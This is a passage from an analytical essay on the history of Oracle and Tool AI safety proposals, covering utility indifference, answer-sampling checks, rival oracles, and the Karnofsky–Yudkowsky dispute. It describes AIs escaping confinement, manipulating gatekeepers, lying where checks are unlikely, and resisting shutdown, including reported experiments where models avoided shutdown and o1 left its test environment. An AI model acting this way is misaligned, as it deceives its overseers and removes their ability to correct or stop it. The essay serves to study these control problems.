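- v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), if X = 1

The correction raises or lowers the utility of all the worlds where the explosives detonate by the same amount, so that their average utility equals that of the worlds where the explosives fail. The AI then has nothing to gain by changing the odds of detonation.

For example, an AI whose goal is to acquire computers will get 1,000 of them if it escapes and none if it fails or is blown up. It can cut the detonator wire before it escapes, but doing so might alert the guard, so this plan succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If it ignores the wire, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting out of the building, but the guard then always presses the detonator button, which works 99 per cent of the time.

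| Plan | Value under *u* | Value under *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the wire, then escape | 0.80 × 1,000 = 800 | 0.80 × 1,000 = 800 |
| Ignore the wire | 0.90 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9 | 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 |

The AI cuts the wire under its original utility function, but under the new one it walks past the explosives, and the guard almost certainly destroys it. This method doesn't require anyone to know what else the AI wants or to define "escape".

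A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong's post on the idea, realised that the AI would act as if it were certain that the explosives would fail, and suggested giving it that false belief directly. Armstrong thought this less wise, because an AI that somehow survived an explosion would have seen something it considered impossible, and might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs.

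The same commenter noticed a more serious limit. The AI is indifferent only to the event that its builders choose. If the guard could also telephone the power station to cut the electricity, the AI would still care about that. It would keep appearing cooperative until it could defeat every countermeasure except the explosives, and by then the explosives might not matter much. Armstrong replied that the AI might at least deal with the other safeguards first, which would give people some time, and he agreed that explosives were not an ideal example.

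Other commenters argued that anyone who could read an AI's utility function well enough to edit it wouldn't need the trick. Armstrong reasonably replied that a person could see the whole function and still be unable to tell what kind of world it would lead to, and that the correction is far simpler than the function it corrects. But this reply assumes that the AI has a separate utility function somewhere in its code, which a machine trained by reward may not have.

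Armstrong expected an AI that rewrites itself to keep the correction through each rewrite, but he could not prove it. The AI might also defeat the purpose of the correction by placing a higher value on defecting in worlds where nobody ever makes the measurement.

### An oracle that doesn't care who reads it

Armstrong suggested sending each of an oracle's answers through a device that has a tiny chance of erasing the answer before anyone reads it. The builders then make the oracle indifferent between erasure and delivery, so it chooses its answer as if nobody will ever see it. The oracle gains no more from persuading the researcher to install new processors than from writing the same words and having the device erase them.

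This removes the motive to manipulate, which was the main worry about both willing oracles and boxed agents. It doesn't give the oracle a motive to answer well, so the builders also need a way to score the answer that doesn't depend on its reader. Armstrong's later counterfactual oracles use a similar idea. An oracle that is indifferent to its readers is also indifferent to harming them, and could still recommend a poisonous drug by mistake as easily as before.

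### What became of indifference

Researchers later applied indifference, with some success, to the general problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Orseau and Armstrong used indifference in 2016 to produce versions of popular learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions.

Indifference works less well for an AI that can build other machines. *Human Control* (2023) points out that an indifferent AI has no reason to prepare for a shutdown order, so it may create helpers that ignore one. A 2015 paper by Soares, Armstrong, Yudkowsky and another colleague listed five requirements for an AI with a shutdown button, including that any new agents it creates should also accept shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that the designs in that paper provably failed this requirement.

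The compensation must also be precise. Suppose an AI expects a utility of 100 if it keeps running. Compensation of 99.9 for shutting down gives it a slight reason to avoid the button, and 100.1 gives it a slight reason to press the button itself. At exactly 100 its choice is undefined, which *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) treats as a defect in itself. Armstrong's formula sets the compensation automatically, but its accuracy depends on how well the AI can estimate the two averages. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers the balance nearly impossible to get right. Another proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), claims to convert any goal into one that meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for the one about new agents.

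Researchers still disagree about whether an AI would resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual case for expecting resistance needs further assumptions about what else the AI values, because an AI that also cared about human welfare might accept shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He also examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Three leading models stopped resisting when a team at Google DeepMind told them exactly how to comply.

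Thorstad is right that confusion about instructions explains much of this behaviour, and a maths exercise is weak evidence of how a machine close to causing a catastrophe would act. He also points out that the technical solutions make an AI perform worse, so it matters how likely the resistance is. That loss of performance may be more acceptable in an oracle, because a machine that its owners reset after every answer has little need for a strong interest in its own future.

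### Checking a sample of the answers

The remaining methods are meant to catch an oracle that lies. The companion paper recommends asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then thoroughly checking a random selection of the answers. The owners must choose which answers to check after the oracle has replied, because an oracle that can tell in advance which questions are tests can answer those honestly and lie on the rest.

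Suppose they check 1,000 answers and find no errors. An oracle that was wrong 0.3 per cent of the time would pass this test with a probability of

0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05

so the owners can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. As Armstrong says, the estimate is equally good however many questions they have asked.

The error rate is the wrong thing to measure if one lie would be enough. If the owners check 1,000 answers out of 10,000, their chance of catching a dishonest oracle depends on how often it lies:

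| Lies among 10,000 answers | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

Armstrong hoped that the risk of being caught would also make the oracle behave better, but it might not. Suppose an agent has 10 computers, will have 1,000 if its one lie goes unchecked, and will lose everything if the owners catch it. If the owners check a tenth of the answers, lying gives the agent an expected 900 computers, while honesty leaves it with 10. The owners would have to check more than 99 per cent of the answers to make honesty the better choice.

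Sampling is still a good way to find ordinary mistakes, and it is one of the few methods here that give the owners a numerical estimate. But it is restricted to questions that people could solve, which excludes the problems for which the owners most need a superhuman machine.

### Traps and rival oracles

A honey-pot is a trap that puts something useful to the AI, such as extra computing power or the answer it is looking for, where its instructions forbid it to go. Armstrong thinks honey-pots are important during early development but almost useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap and avoid it. Passing the test would then not show whether the AI was honest or just clever enough to spot the trap.

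The owners could also put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate with one another. A lie would go undetected only if all of them told the same one. If there are 1,000 equally plausible false explanations for the tumour's resistance, two dishonest oracles choosing at random will agree once in 1,000 cases, and three will agree once in a million.

This protection disappears when answers are short. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so two oracles that both want to lie will always agree. The owners therefore have to choose between short answers, which limit persuasion, and long ones, which make lies harder to coordinate. The oracles must also be quite different, because copies of one program would probably pick the same lie without communicating. Armstrong wants them to have different motivations and not to know each other's, and this is one of the few cases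 where he thinks it worth restricting what they learn.

Overall, he thinks checks are probably too uncertain to rely on. The arithmetic supports this view for lies that a clever oracle tells once.

### What to ask

Choosing the questions carefully is itself a safeguard. An oracle can work out the shape of a protein without knowing much about people, but to explain how to end a war it would need the same skills as a manipulator. Technical questions also tend to have testable answers, and they suit the nested virtual machines, which Armstrong thought worth using mainly for technical work.

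Even a truthful oracle can give a disastrous answer to a careless question. In the discussion of *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, a commenter imagined a user asking how to minimize future human deaths. The oracle tells him to insert a certain gene into his DNA. Any method that kills everyone now fits the request, because nobody is left to die later.

Armstrong advised users to ask about the consequences, in more than one way, before acting on an answer. This would catch many accidents, including that one if the user asked what the gene does. Another commenter objected that no answer could cover all "the consequences" of an action, so the oracle would again need to know what people value to choose which to mention. Asking more questions also produces more text to read, which works against the limit on output.

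### Owners and rivals

*Thinking inside the box* treats the people around an oracle as part of the problem. Even if the oracle never leaves its box, its owners could do enormous harm by using its answers for selfish or destructive purposes. A group with the only oracle would have an advantage over everyone else in business, politics and war. Its rivals would have reason to steal the oracle, attack it, or rush to build their own with fewer precautions.

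The AI could exploit this. In a companion paper, Armstrong expects it to be better than any human at playing on rivalries and weaknesses in institutions. It might tell its owners, truthfully or not, that a competitor will have an oracle within six months and that they could stay ahead if they stopped resetting theirs. A gatekeeper who would never release the AI for money might agree to stop the resets out of fear.

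Commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed about what would happen if many groups had oracles. One thought this would be stable, because the owners of any three quarters of them could restrain the rest, much as nuclear powers have deterred one another. He expected their oracles to help defend against a new weapon, such as an engineered virus. Another replied that the nuclear stand-off was a very small sample to rely on when so much was at stake. The comparison also fails if attack is easier than defence. A virus may need only one successful release, and its victims may not know whom to retaliate against.

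### The oracle's own interests

*Thinking inside the box* also discusses the ethics of confining a mind that may have interests. If an oracle could suffer, or had a life that mattered to it, many of the precautions would be hard to defend. Its owners would be keeping it in solitary confinement surrounded by explosives, erasing its memory after each answer and destroying it if it failed a test. An oracle that predicted people's behaviour by simulating them in detail might also create other minds, which the next reset would destroy.

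The harm of confinement depends partly on the AI's goals. Confinement frustrates a boxed agent whose goals lie outside the box, but it does much less harm to a willing oracle, which achieves its goals by answering well. With utility indifference, the builders alter the AI's utility function so that it doesn't mind if the guard blows it up, but few people would accept such an alteration as an excuse for killing a human.

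Owners could reduce the possible wrong at little expense by saving the oracle's state before each reset instead of erasing it, so that somebody could restore it later. The saved copy would need guarding like the original. Confinement seems justified even for a being with interests when the alternative is a serious risk to everybody alive, as quarantine can be for a person who has done nothing wrong. That argument wouldn't justify confining an oracle forever for profit.

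### Discouraging, but probably safer

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe their review of control methods as "a generally discouraging exercise". They find that physical barriers are not enough and that the other methods are insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. Yet they conclude that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that acts freely. They argue that keeping an AI contained and getting accurate answers from it are simpler problems than making a general AI safe, and that a box makes many other precautions possible or more effective.

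The methods for controlling an oracle can be discouraging and still leave it safer than a free AI, just as a treatment that saves one patient in ten is discouraging but better than nothing. Comparing an oracle with a free AI assumes that the people who built the oracle would otherwise have built a free AI. If they would otherwise have built nothing, the oracle adds to the danger.

The companion paper recommends steering advanced AI research towards oracles and says there are "strong reasons" to believe that they are safer, where *Thinking inside the box* says only "reasons". But the companion paper is not entirely consistent about how much easier an oracle would be. It estimates that safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle, but says some pages later that designing a friendly utility function for an oracle is "not much simpler" than designing one for any other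 AI.

The large estimate comes from Armstrong's argument that groups with opposed values would all accept the same safe oracle. That argument covers only the values on which people differ. Nearly everyone agrees that cancer drugs should not cause blindness and that a plan for peace should leave people alive. Shared values like these also need a lot of description, and an oracle that chooses which facts to mention may need all of them.

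### An oracle for Hitler and Gandhi

Armstrong's post turns the argument into a parable. A television host asks Hitler and Gandhi what they would want from an all-powerful AI, and each begins an endless list that the other would hate. When the host asks what they would want from an oracle, both give the same one-sentence answer, that it should stay in its box and answer accurately.

Readers soon objected that Gandhi would not want Hitler's oracle to explain how to make a biological weapon. Armstrong replied that each man would still want much the same from his own oracle. That is true, but it makes "safe" mean safe for the owner, when the answers also affect everyone else.

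Another reader noted that both men would also have agreed on "obey my commands", which nobody thinks describes a safe genie. Agreement on a short sentence doesn't show that it is easy to turn into code. Armstrong answered that a safe genie would have to understand its master's intentions and extend them sensibly to unusual cases, which he thought would probably require full friendliness. He believed an oracle would not require it, but admitted this was a judgement call. A third reader imagined a paperclip manufacturer who asks an oracle how to make paperclips and receives the design of a machine that will turn everything into paperclips. When he asks for a method he would be willing to use, the oracle gives him a similar machine that looks harmless. On this view, using an oracle only moves the difficulty from building the AI to phrasing the question.

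The argument is more convincing as a point about cooperation. Groups building a general AI will each try to shape its goals to suit themselves, while groups building oracles could share their work on confinement and accuracy, since confining Gandhi's oracle better need not make Hitler's more dangerous to Gandhi. Armstrong also thought people are much better at correcting mistakes than preventing them, and he hoped to use a safe oracle to help design a Friendly AI.

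The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later made a related argument in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He wanted a high technical barrier between the AIs that people use and the free-roaming ones that they forbid. If a company builds an agent that asks permission before it acts, a rogue employee could delete the code that asks. An oracle would be harder to convert if turning it into an agent took real research. The barrier is much lower if the employee can write a program that asks the oracle what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again.

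## 2012: Karnofsky's objection and the dispute over tool AI

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom usually assumed that an oracle would be an agent with a utility function. Holden Karnofsky questioned that assumption in May 2012, when GiveWell was evaluating the Singularity Institute (SI), the research charity where Yudkowsky worked. GiveWell did not recommend SI, and in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) gave as one reason that SI had neglected a safer way to use advanced AI. He meant a "tool", a program that works out how to achieve a goal and shows the result to a person, who decides what to do with it.

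Karnofsky had shown a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director. Muehlhauser thought the complaint about tools was mistaken, but he admitted that SI had never answered it in clear writing.

### Two kinds of oracle and a tool

A forum member reposted the complaint separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In it, Karnofsky says that the discussions he had seen presented an oracle as an Unfriendly AI "trapped in a box". On this view, the oracle is a boxed agent driven by a utility function, and people hope to control it by coercion (barriers, threats or shutdown), whatever its goals.

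Karnofsky also mentioned a second reading, the willing oracle, in which the builders design the utility function so carefully that the AI ends up "wishing" to answer questions helpfully. He thought this utility function would probably be as hard to design as a Friendly AI's. He traced this reading to his 2011 correspondence with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who defended SI's work.

The correspondence does not describe such a design in any detail. Tallinn comes closest when he remarks that an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximizing the probability that its answer is true (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky called his own proposal "a form of Oracle" in 2011. A year later he contrasted it with oracles, although the design had hardly changed.

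Karnofsky's tool is not trapped and has no motivations, so the words "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" do not apply to it. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone on purpose.

### How accurate the description was

Karnofsky's phrase "trapped in a box" fits the best-known discussions of oracles well. The AI-box experiments are about a machine that tries to get out, and Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves as prisoners. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* sets out to analyse the boxing of a "potentially unfriendly superintelligence".

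But the word "potentially" matters. Armstrong and his Oxford colleagues wanted a box as a precaution, because nobody would know what the AI wanted. They also wrote at length about motivational control, where Armstrong saw the most room for progress. They would have had little reason to spend so much effort on changing what an oracle wants if they had expected every oracle to be hostile.

One forum commenter insisted that "oracle" had always meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, and cited older discussions, including a 2007 email by Yudkowsky. He thought Karnofsky was alone in taking it to mean any Unfriendly AI in a box. Bostrom's 2005 specification supports the commenter's definition, but the popular games and analogies would have given most readers Karnofsky's impression.

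Another participant pointed out that Karnofsky's argument did not depend on which reading was more common, because both described agents with utility functions and he was proposing something that was not an agent. Karnofsky was largely right that SI's publications had neglected this idea. He cited Omohundro, who defined an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, a definition that excludes tools. Legg had defended something similar to a tool in the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness*, but that discussion had ended without agreement.

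### Why the prisoner was assumed to be hostile

Writers pictured an unfriendly agent partly because they thought most possible goals were dangerous. Yudkowsky later summarised the reasoning in a list of questions to the economist Bryan Caplan, which Caplan (2016) reproduces with his answers. The list begins with the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The next item is instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's drives. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would still have a use for the atoms in people. If both claims are true and nobody knows a powerful agent's goals, the safest guess is that people are an obstacle to them.

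Caplan agreed that AIs would not be "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the first item too full of jargon to judge. Accepting it would not have committed him to much, because orthogonality is a claim about which goals are possible. Almost every possible sequence of letters is gibberish, but most printed books are not, because writers do not choose letters at random. Likewise, knowing how many possible goals are dangerous is little help in predicting which goals developers will produce. Supporters of the hostile prisoner picture also need to show that developers cannot aim accurately at a good goal. Yudkowsky thought they could not, at least without a great deal of new theory.

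Theorists also expected advanced AIs to have utility functions. Eric Drexler, whose plans for confining superhuman machines Vinge had attacked in 1993, observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that researchers typically imagined a superintelligence as a rational agent that pursues utility. This model was originally developed as an idealised description of human decision makers. It was attractive because people could use it to work out what a machine would do without knowing how anyone would build it. The example of the computer-collecting agent, for instance, needs only a goal and two probabilities. Because the model was so convenient, people could easily forget that the machine might not be an agent.

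The third reason was caution. Confinement that can hold a hostile superintelligence can also hold a harmless tool, so someone who designs for the worst case need not know which kind of system they are confining. Tallinn put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 10 per cent or more, and compared himself to a terminally ill person looking for a cure.

Dario Amodei, who later became head of Anthropic, took part in the phone call that began the exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn. Tallinn had compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what people expected that trying to defuse it would set it off. He thought it most likely that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply to what actually happened.

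Planning for the worst case is sensible when the precautions have few drawbacks. But strict limits on an oracle's answers make it much less useful, and confinement doesn't prevent unintended errors, such as a flaw in a drug design. If the system is only a tool, like a calculator, those errors are the danger to guard against.

### Muehlhauser and Dewey's taxonomy

Two months before Karnofsky's essay appeared, Muehlhauser's *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (2012) tried to classify the proposals, drawing on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher. It divides oracles into "True Oracle AIs", which have the goal of answering questions, and "Oracular non-AIs", which have no goals. Muehlhauser argues that many of the proposals are either unsafe or FAI-complete.

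A True Oracle acts on the world through its answers, so Muehlhauser thinks it is safe only if its goal is fully compatible with human values. Its designers would have to forbid it from seizing resources, threatening people, resisting shutdown, tricking its users into asking easier questions, or building a substitute user who asks only easy ones. He thinks this list is virtually endless, so he calls the task FAI-complete, meaning that solving it requires solving Friendly AI.

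A commenter objected that this had not been proved, and gave a deliberately silly counterexample. An AI whose goal is "if you are outside the box, go wild; otherwise stay in it and be friendly" is safe in a box and terrible outside one, so some goals are safe for a boxed oracle but not for a free AI. The example shows that the goal and the box have to be judged together, though it does not show how to build a useful oracle.

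Muehlhauser divides the goalless systems into three types:

- An **advisor** works out what people ought to do. It needs a complete account of human values, which makes it FAI-complete.
- A **question-answerer** takes any question. If it can say what people ought to do, it is as hard to build as an advisor. If it can't, Muehlhauser thinks many of its recommendations will be unsafe, because it cannot tell which outcomes people would hate.
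- A **predictor** gives probabilities for future events. Its forecasts may change those events.

To illustrate the argument about predictors, suppose that publishing a low forecast of a bank's chance of failure leaves that chance at 2 per cent, while publishing a high one causes a panic that raises it to 90 per cent. Forecasts of 2 per cent and 90 per cent would then both be accurate. Muehlhauser concludes that a powerful predictor has an implicit goal of making the world match its forecasts. As several commenters noticed, this goes too far. The predictor needs some way to settle on one of the two numbers, but it might report the first consistent answer it finds, without preferring either outcome, and that report could still cause a panic.

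Critics of the section on question-answerers thought it described ordinary life. One said he already used tools that could not tell him what was safe, and he decided that for himself. The worst he could imagine was a machine that misunderstood a request for a cake recipe and described self-replicating nanobots instead. Another replied that a good enough answer might violate an unstated assumption, and that users might not notice until too late. The first critic's best response was that new drugs and organisms must already pass safety tests, and that an accidental error by a machine without goals seems no more likely to pass them undetected than one by a well-meaning scientist.

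Tool AI belongs among the Oracular non-AIs and is closest to a question-answerer. It needs no account of what people ought to do, because its user supplies the goal. But the second half of Muehlhauser's dilemma still applies, since a user who leaves something out of the goal may get a dangerous plan.

| Machine | In Karnofsky's essay | In Muehlhauser's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed agent | Unfriendly AI "trapped in a box" | No category |
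| Willing oracle | Agent "wishing" to answer | True Oracle AI |
| Calculator | Tool AI | Oracular non-AI |

### One journey, two programs

Karnofsky's standard example of a tool was Google Maps. Suppose that the cancer researcher has to get a box of tumour samples to the airport. A tool and an agent would both start as follows:

1. Take the existing data, such as the road map and the current traffic, as fixed.
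2. List some possible routes.
3. Predict how long each would take: 38 minutes through the tunnel, 41 by the ring road and 52 through the centre.
4. Rank the tunnel first.

The tool then displays the three routes. The researcher knows that the chemical she packed the samples in is not allowed in the tunnel, so she takes the ring road. The agent sends a driverless car into the tunnel.

The two programs can share all their code up to the last step. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, and he expected this to be true of a general AI too. IBM's Watson, which had played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its best guesses and their scores without speaking. He called it a category error to say that a route-planning program "wants" a short journey, because it calculates the shortest route but has no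 instructions to bring about a short journey.

People had raised three objections to tool AI in conversation. The first was that a general AI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent in the process. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. The second was that a tool might do something dangerous to collect data. One commenter imagined a map program that diverts driverless cars to measure traffic, causing them to run over pedestrians. Karnofsky replied that a tool would work with the data it had and could report that more would be useful.

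The last objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before anyone else did. Karnofsky answered that a person reckless enough to do that would not slow down to apply SI's theories about Friendliness, so the remedy was security against such people. This is a fair criticism of SI's plans, but Karnofsky was also conceding that safe tools would not stop anybody from building agents.

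### What Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed on

In the emails, Karnofsky wrote out his tool as a short program that turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. He thought that only the prediction function needed to do more than people and computers already could, and that it could copy the way humans predict, but on faster hardware.

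Tallinn pointed out that someone could easily turn this program into an agent by adding a second program, which he called the "master", to act on its answers. He imagined a master that repeatedly queries the first program for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that adding a master would probably be trivial. He also agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried most about someone using it to take over the world.

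Karnofsky claimed only that a tool would not deceive its user, and that it would be safe in the hands of well-meaning people who accepted checks on their power. Removing the machine's goals does nothing to solve the problem of who has access to it, which Wilson had raised about oracles in 2005.

They still disagreed about how likely any of this was. Tallinn considered a scenario in which the first general AI is a tool, has no harmful side effects and is never used to make another kind of AI. He gave it less than a 10 per cent chance simply because it requires so many things to go right, and probably less than 1 per cent after considering the other evidence. But three independent conditions that are each 80 per cent likely will all hold about half the time. To get below 10 per cent, Tallinn must also have thought at least one of the conditions was unlikely.

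### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012. He described Karnofsky's tool as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", which put it back in the category Karnofsky had tried to distinguish it from. He wrote that it might turn out to be the best approach, but that its builders would face most of the same problems as the builders of a Friendly AI and need most of the same skills.

His technical argument began with the step that predicts the outcome of every possible action. Even Google Maps does not check every route, and no machine could check every plan for curing a disease. The machine has to search selectively, so its answer depends on which plans its search can easily generate as well as on the user's goal.

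He also thought that copying the human method onto faster hardware would not be enough. His example was Rubik's Cube. By his account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can solve every position in so few moves by intuition, however quickly they think, so people had to study the structure of the puzzle and invent a new algorithm. A tool that outperforms humanity on hard problems would have to do original research of this kind, and write and run its own programs. This makes it harder to believe that prediction would be one tidy function that its programmers understand.

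The last step, reporting the plan, is no simpler. In Yudkowsky's first example, someone who asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move could receive a tree of billions of positions. In his second, a medical tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but nobody can confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. The second example is weaker, because a laboratory can make the protein and look at its shape. A plan to reform a country's government can't be tested that way.

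One remedy is to have the machine choose explanations that people understand, but it needs a measure of success to do so, and Yudkowsky thought that each simple measure would fail. If the tool scores explanations by how accurate the user's beliefs are afterwards, it may choose a harmful prediction that comes true because the user believes it. One reader's example was a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself in despair. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction of his early death has come true. If the tool instead scores explanations by how good the eventual outcome is, a lie will score higher than the truth whenever it leads people to a better result.

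These examples show that a program which picks its words for their effect on the reader is more than a calculator, but not that a tool must pick its words that way. Google Maps draws every route by the same fixed method, regardless of which drawing would persuade the driver. Fixed methods of display work well for roads, but it is much less clear whether anyone could devise one for a plan to end a war.

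### Could people read its reasoning?

In the comments, Karnofsky asked about a tool version of AIXI, an idealised AI that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had specified mathematically. AIXI considers every program that could have produced the data it has received and uses these programs to predict what data it will receive next. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's programmers would have no idea what those programs were modelling. One might represent the world as atoms and another in terms that no human would recognise. The programmers could ask AIXI which action would lead to a certain pattern on its camera, but they could not ask which action would save a patient, because nobody would know which part of its model represented the patient.

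Karnofsky thought that ordinary software had solved this problem many times. Google Maps does not process roads the way he thinks about them, but its designers gave it a display that he understands. Yudkowsky replied that a route planner is a poor guide to something as complex as a human brain. He pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and anyone would struggle to say why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its designers had good ways of finding out, since they had kept improving it, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

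Readers of Armstrong's post on the dispute, *Tools versus agents*, had a similar argument about spam filters. One noted that a simple filter sorts email far faster than any person, and that people know exactly how it works. Another answered that engineers who want slightly better results usually switch to a more opaque method. If that pattern holds, opaque tools will tend to replace those whose reasoning people can follow.

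Karnofsky's last comments in the thread were more tentative than his essay. He now found it plausible that general AI would require a substantially different approach from normal software, though he still wanted SI to explain the differences.

### Plans that people will not want to stop

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong argues that a tool's safety depends almost entirely on its summaries. If someone asks a tool how to prevent human suffering, a real plan would consist of actions such as funding a certain laboratory and sending a certain email to a politician, rather than a clearly labelled option such as "kill everyone" or "cure all diseases". The user has to rely on the tool's summary of where these actions lead. If the tool rates a summary by whether people in the future will agree that it was good, it could describe a plan to lobotomise everyone as a cure, since the victims would agree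 afterwards.

People could not fix this by comparing sample summaries and choosing the best, because they would not know what was being summarized. Armstrong thought that they could train the machine on toy problems and make spot checks, but that this would be a weak safeguard for plans that affect the whole future.

He also expected a tool to favour seductive plans. Whether it would depends on what it scores. Suppose it has two plans for treating an epidemic. The first would save 900 patients, but the health minister is only 40 per cent likely to approve it. The second would save 600, and she is 95 per cent likely to approve it because its description is so appealing.

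| | Patients saved if the minister carries it out | Expected patients saved by showing it to her |
|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | 900 | 0.40 × 900 = 360 |
| Seductive plan | 600 | 0.95 × 600 = 570 |

Under Karnofsky's instructions, the tool uses the first column, so it ranks the plain plan higher. A tool that uses the second column chooses what to display based on how it will affect the minister, which makes it an agent whose only action is to talk. One of Armstrong's readers drew much the same distinction, between reporting the plan that scores best and producing the output that scores best.

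The distinction is less secure for long plans. People carry those out over months and may change their minds, so an accurate forecast of a plan's results has to include the chance that they stop. Armstrong imagines a plan that begins with the murders of Abdul, Beatrice and Claude. A tool would not recommend it, because its users would give up after the first two. The tool would give a higher score to a plan that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late. Armstrong's point holds even for a tool that uses the first column. Users could ask each day for a plan they can finish that day, but they would lose much of the benefit of a machine that can plan years ahead.

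In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong added that the best plan should make good use of all the resources of the AI's owners, and the most powerful of these is the AI itself. Many plans would therefore work better if the owners let the AI run them. The tool could recommend this without desiring freedom. Its owners could refuse, provided that the summary made clear what they were agreeing to.

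Armstrong concluded that a tool was only "slightly safer" than a free agent and an oracle was the more sensible compromise. But an oracle that recommends plans has to summarise them, just as a tool does. His oracle also has the box, the short answers and the checks, but a tool's owners could apply all of these to it.

### The competition argument

Even a perfectly safe tool might not matter if everyone preferred to use agents. Tallinn had raised this problem in 2011, predicting that the owners of rival tools would try to cut the time their tools spent waiting for humans. If a tool takes one second to plan a step and its user takes a minute to approve it, the tool is idle 98 per cent of the time. An owner who removes the user gets the same work done 61 times as fast.

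Yudkowsky had noticed that people already choose to let software act without asking them first. A car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture without consulting the driver, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than a person could read a recommendation. Nobody would want these systems to run as tools, though Karnofsky may be right that nearly all software can.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the best-known version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster and more profitable. An agent can learn which data to collect, which experiment to run and which line of thought deserves more computing time, while a system that learns from a fixed set of data is limited to what its designers give it. These are all choices of action, and a system that learns to make them well should learn everything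 else faster.

This argument is convincing about speed and about any subject where progress depends on choosing the next experiment, but less convincing as a claim about all intelligence. A later critic of the essay argued that training a model to predict a large, fixed body of data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into ability, and that agents could then use the model. In that case, most of the intelligence would come from something like a tool, even if the finished product was an agent.

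RAND, a policy research organisation, modelled economic growth from 2025 to 2045 in a world that limits AI to tools and in one that allows agents. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average and ends up three times as large. (A steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after 20 years, so the larger figure presumably reflects how RAND combines its simulations.) The model assumes that people have solved the safety problems of agents, so it measures how economically tempting agents would be but not whether they would be worth the risk.

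Byrnes tried to answer both Yudkowsky and Gwern in August 2019. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* accepts that nobody yet knew how to make an oracle safe, and treats that as a reason for more research. On competition, Byrnes argued that people will always have incentives to build something more powerful and less safe, whichever kind of AI comes first. Humanity would have to coordinate against this at some point, and he thought that would be easier with oracles than with agents. He presented the idea with low confidence. In 2022 he added a note that the post had some errors, which he did not identify, and was "certainly not reflective of my current thinking".

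### What was settled

Developers have largely settled the question of whether people would be content with tools. In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant still thought Karnofsky and his critics had both been fairly wrong, because AI systems had become very general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Since then, AI companies have put great effort into building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to customer demand. It also argues that developers cannot keep an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to fix a broken test.

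The success of agents does not refute Karnofsky's claim that a general AI could work without being an agent. The systems of 2023 did many things that earlier writers had expected to require an agent, and his critics had not proved that those things would. But he had also said that tools should be the default picture of how general AI would work, and on that point the competition argument has proved more accurate.

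Both sides came to accept that a tool without goals could still be extremely dangerous, and that a short program could turn it into an agent. They never agreed on whether a superhuman planner could give summaries its users could trust. This may not have been the main issue for Karnofsky, who recalls (2016) that for some time he had thought his chief disagreement with SI's supporters was over whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is a good enough reason to fund a charity.

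## 2014 to 2020: oracles designed to have no reason to escape

A box doesn't have to be perfect if the oracle inside gains nothing by leaving. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers developed several theoretical designs for such oracles, mostly by changing when the oracle receives its reward instead of trying to teach it human values.

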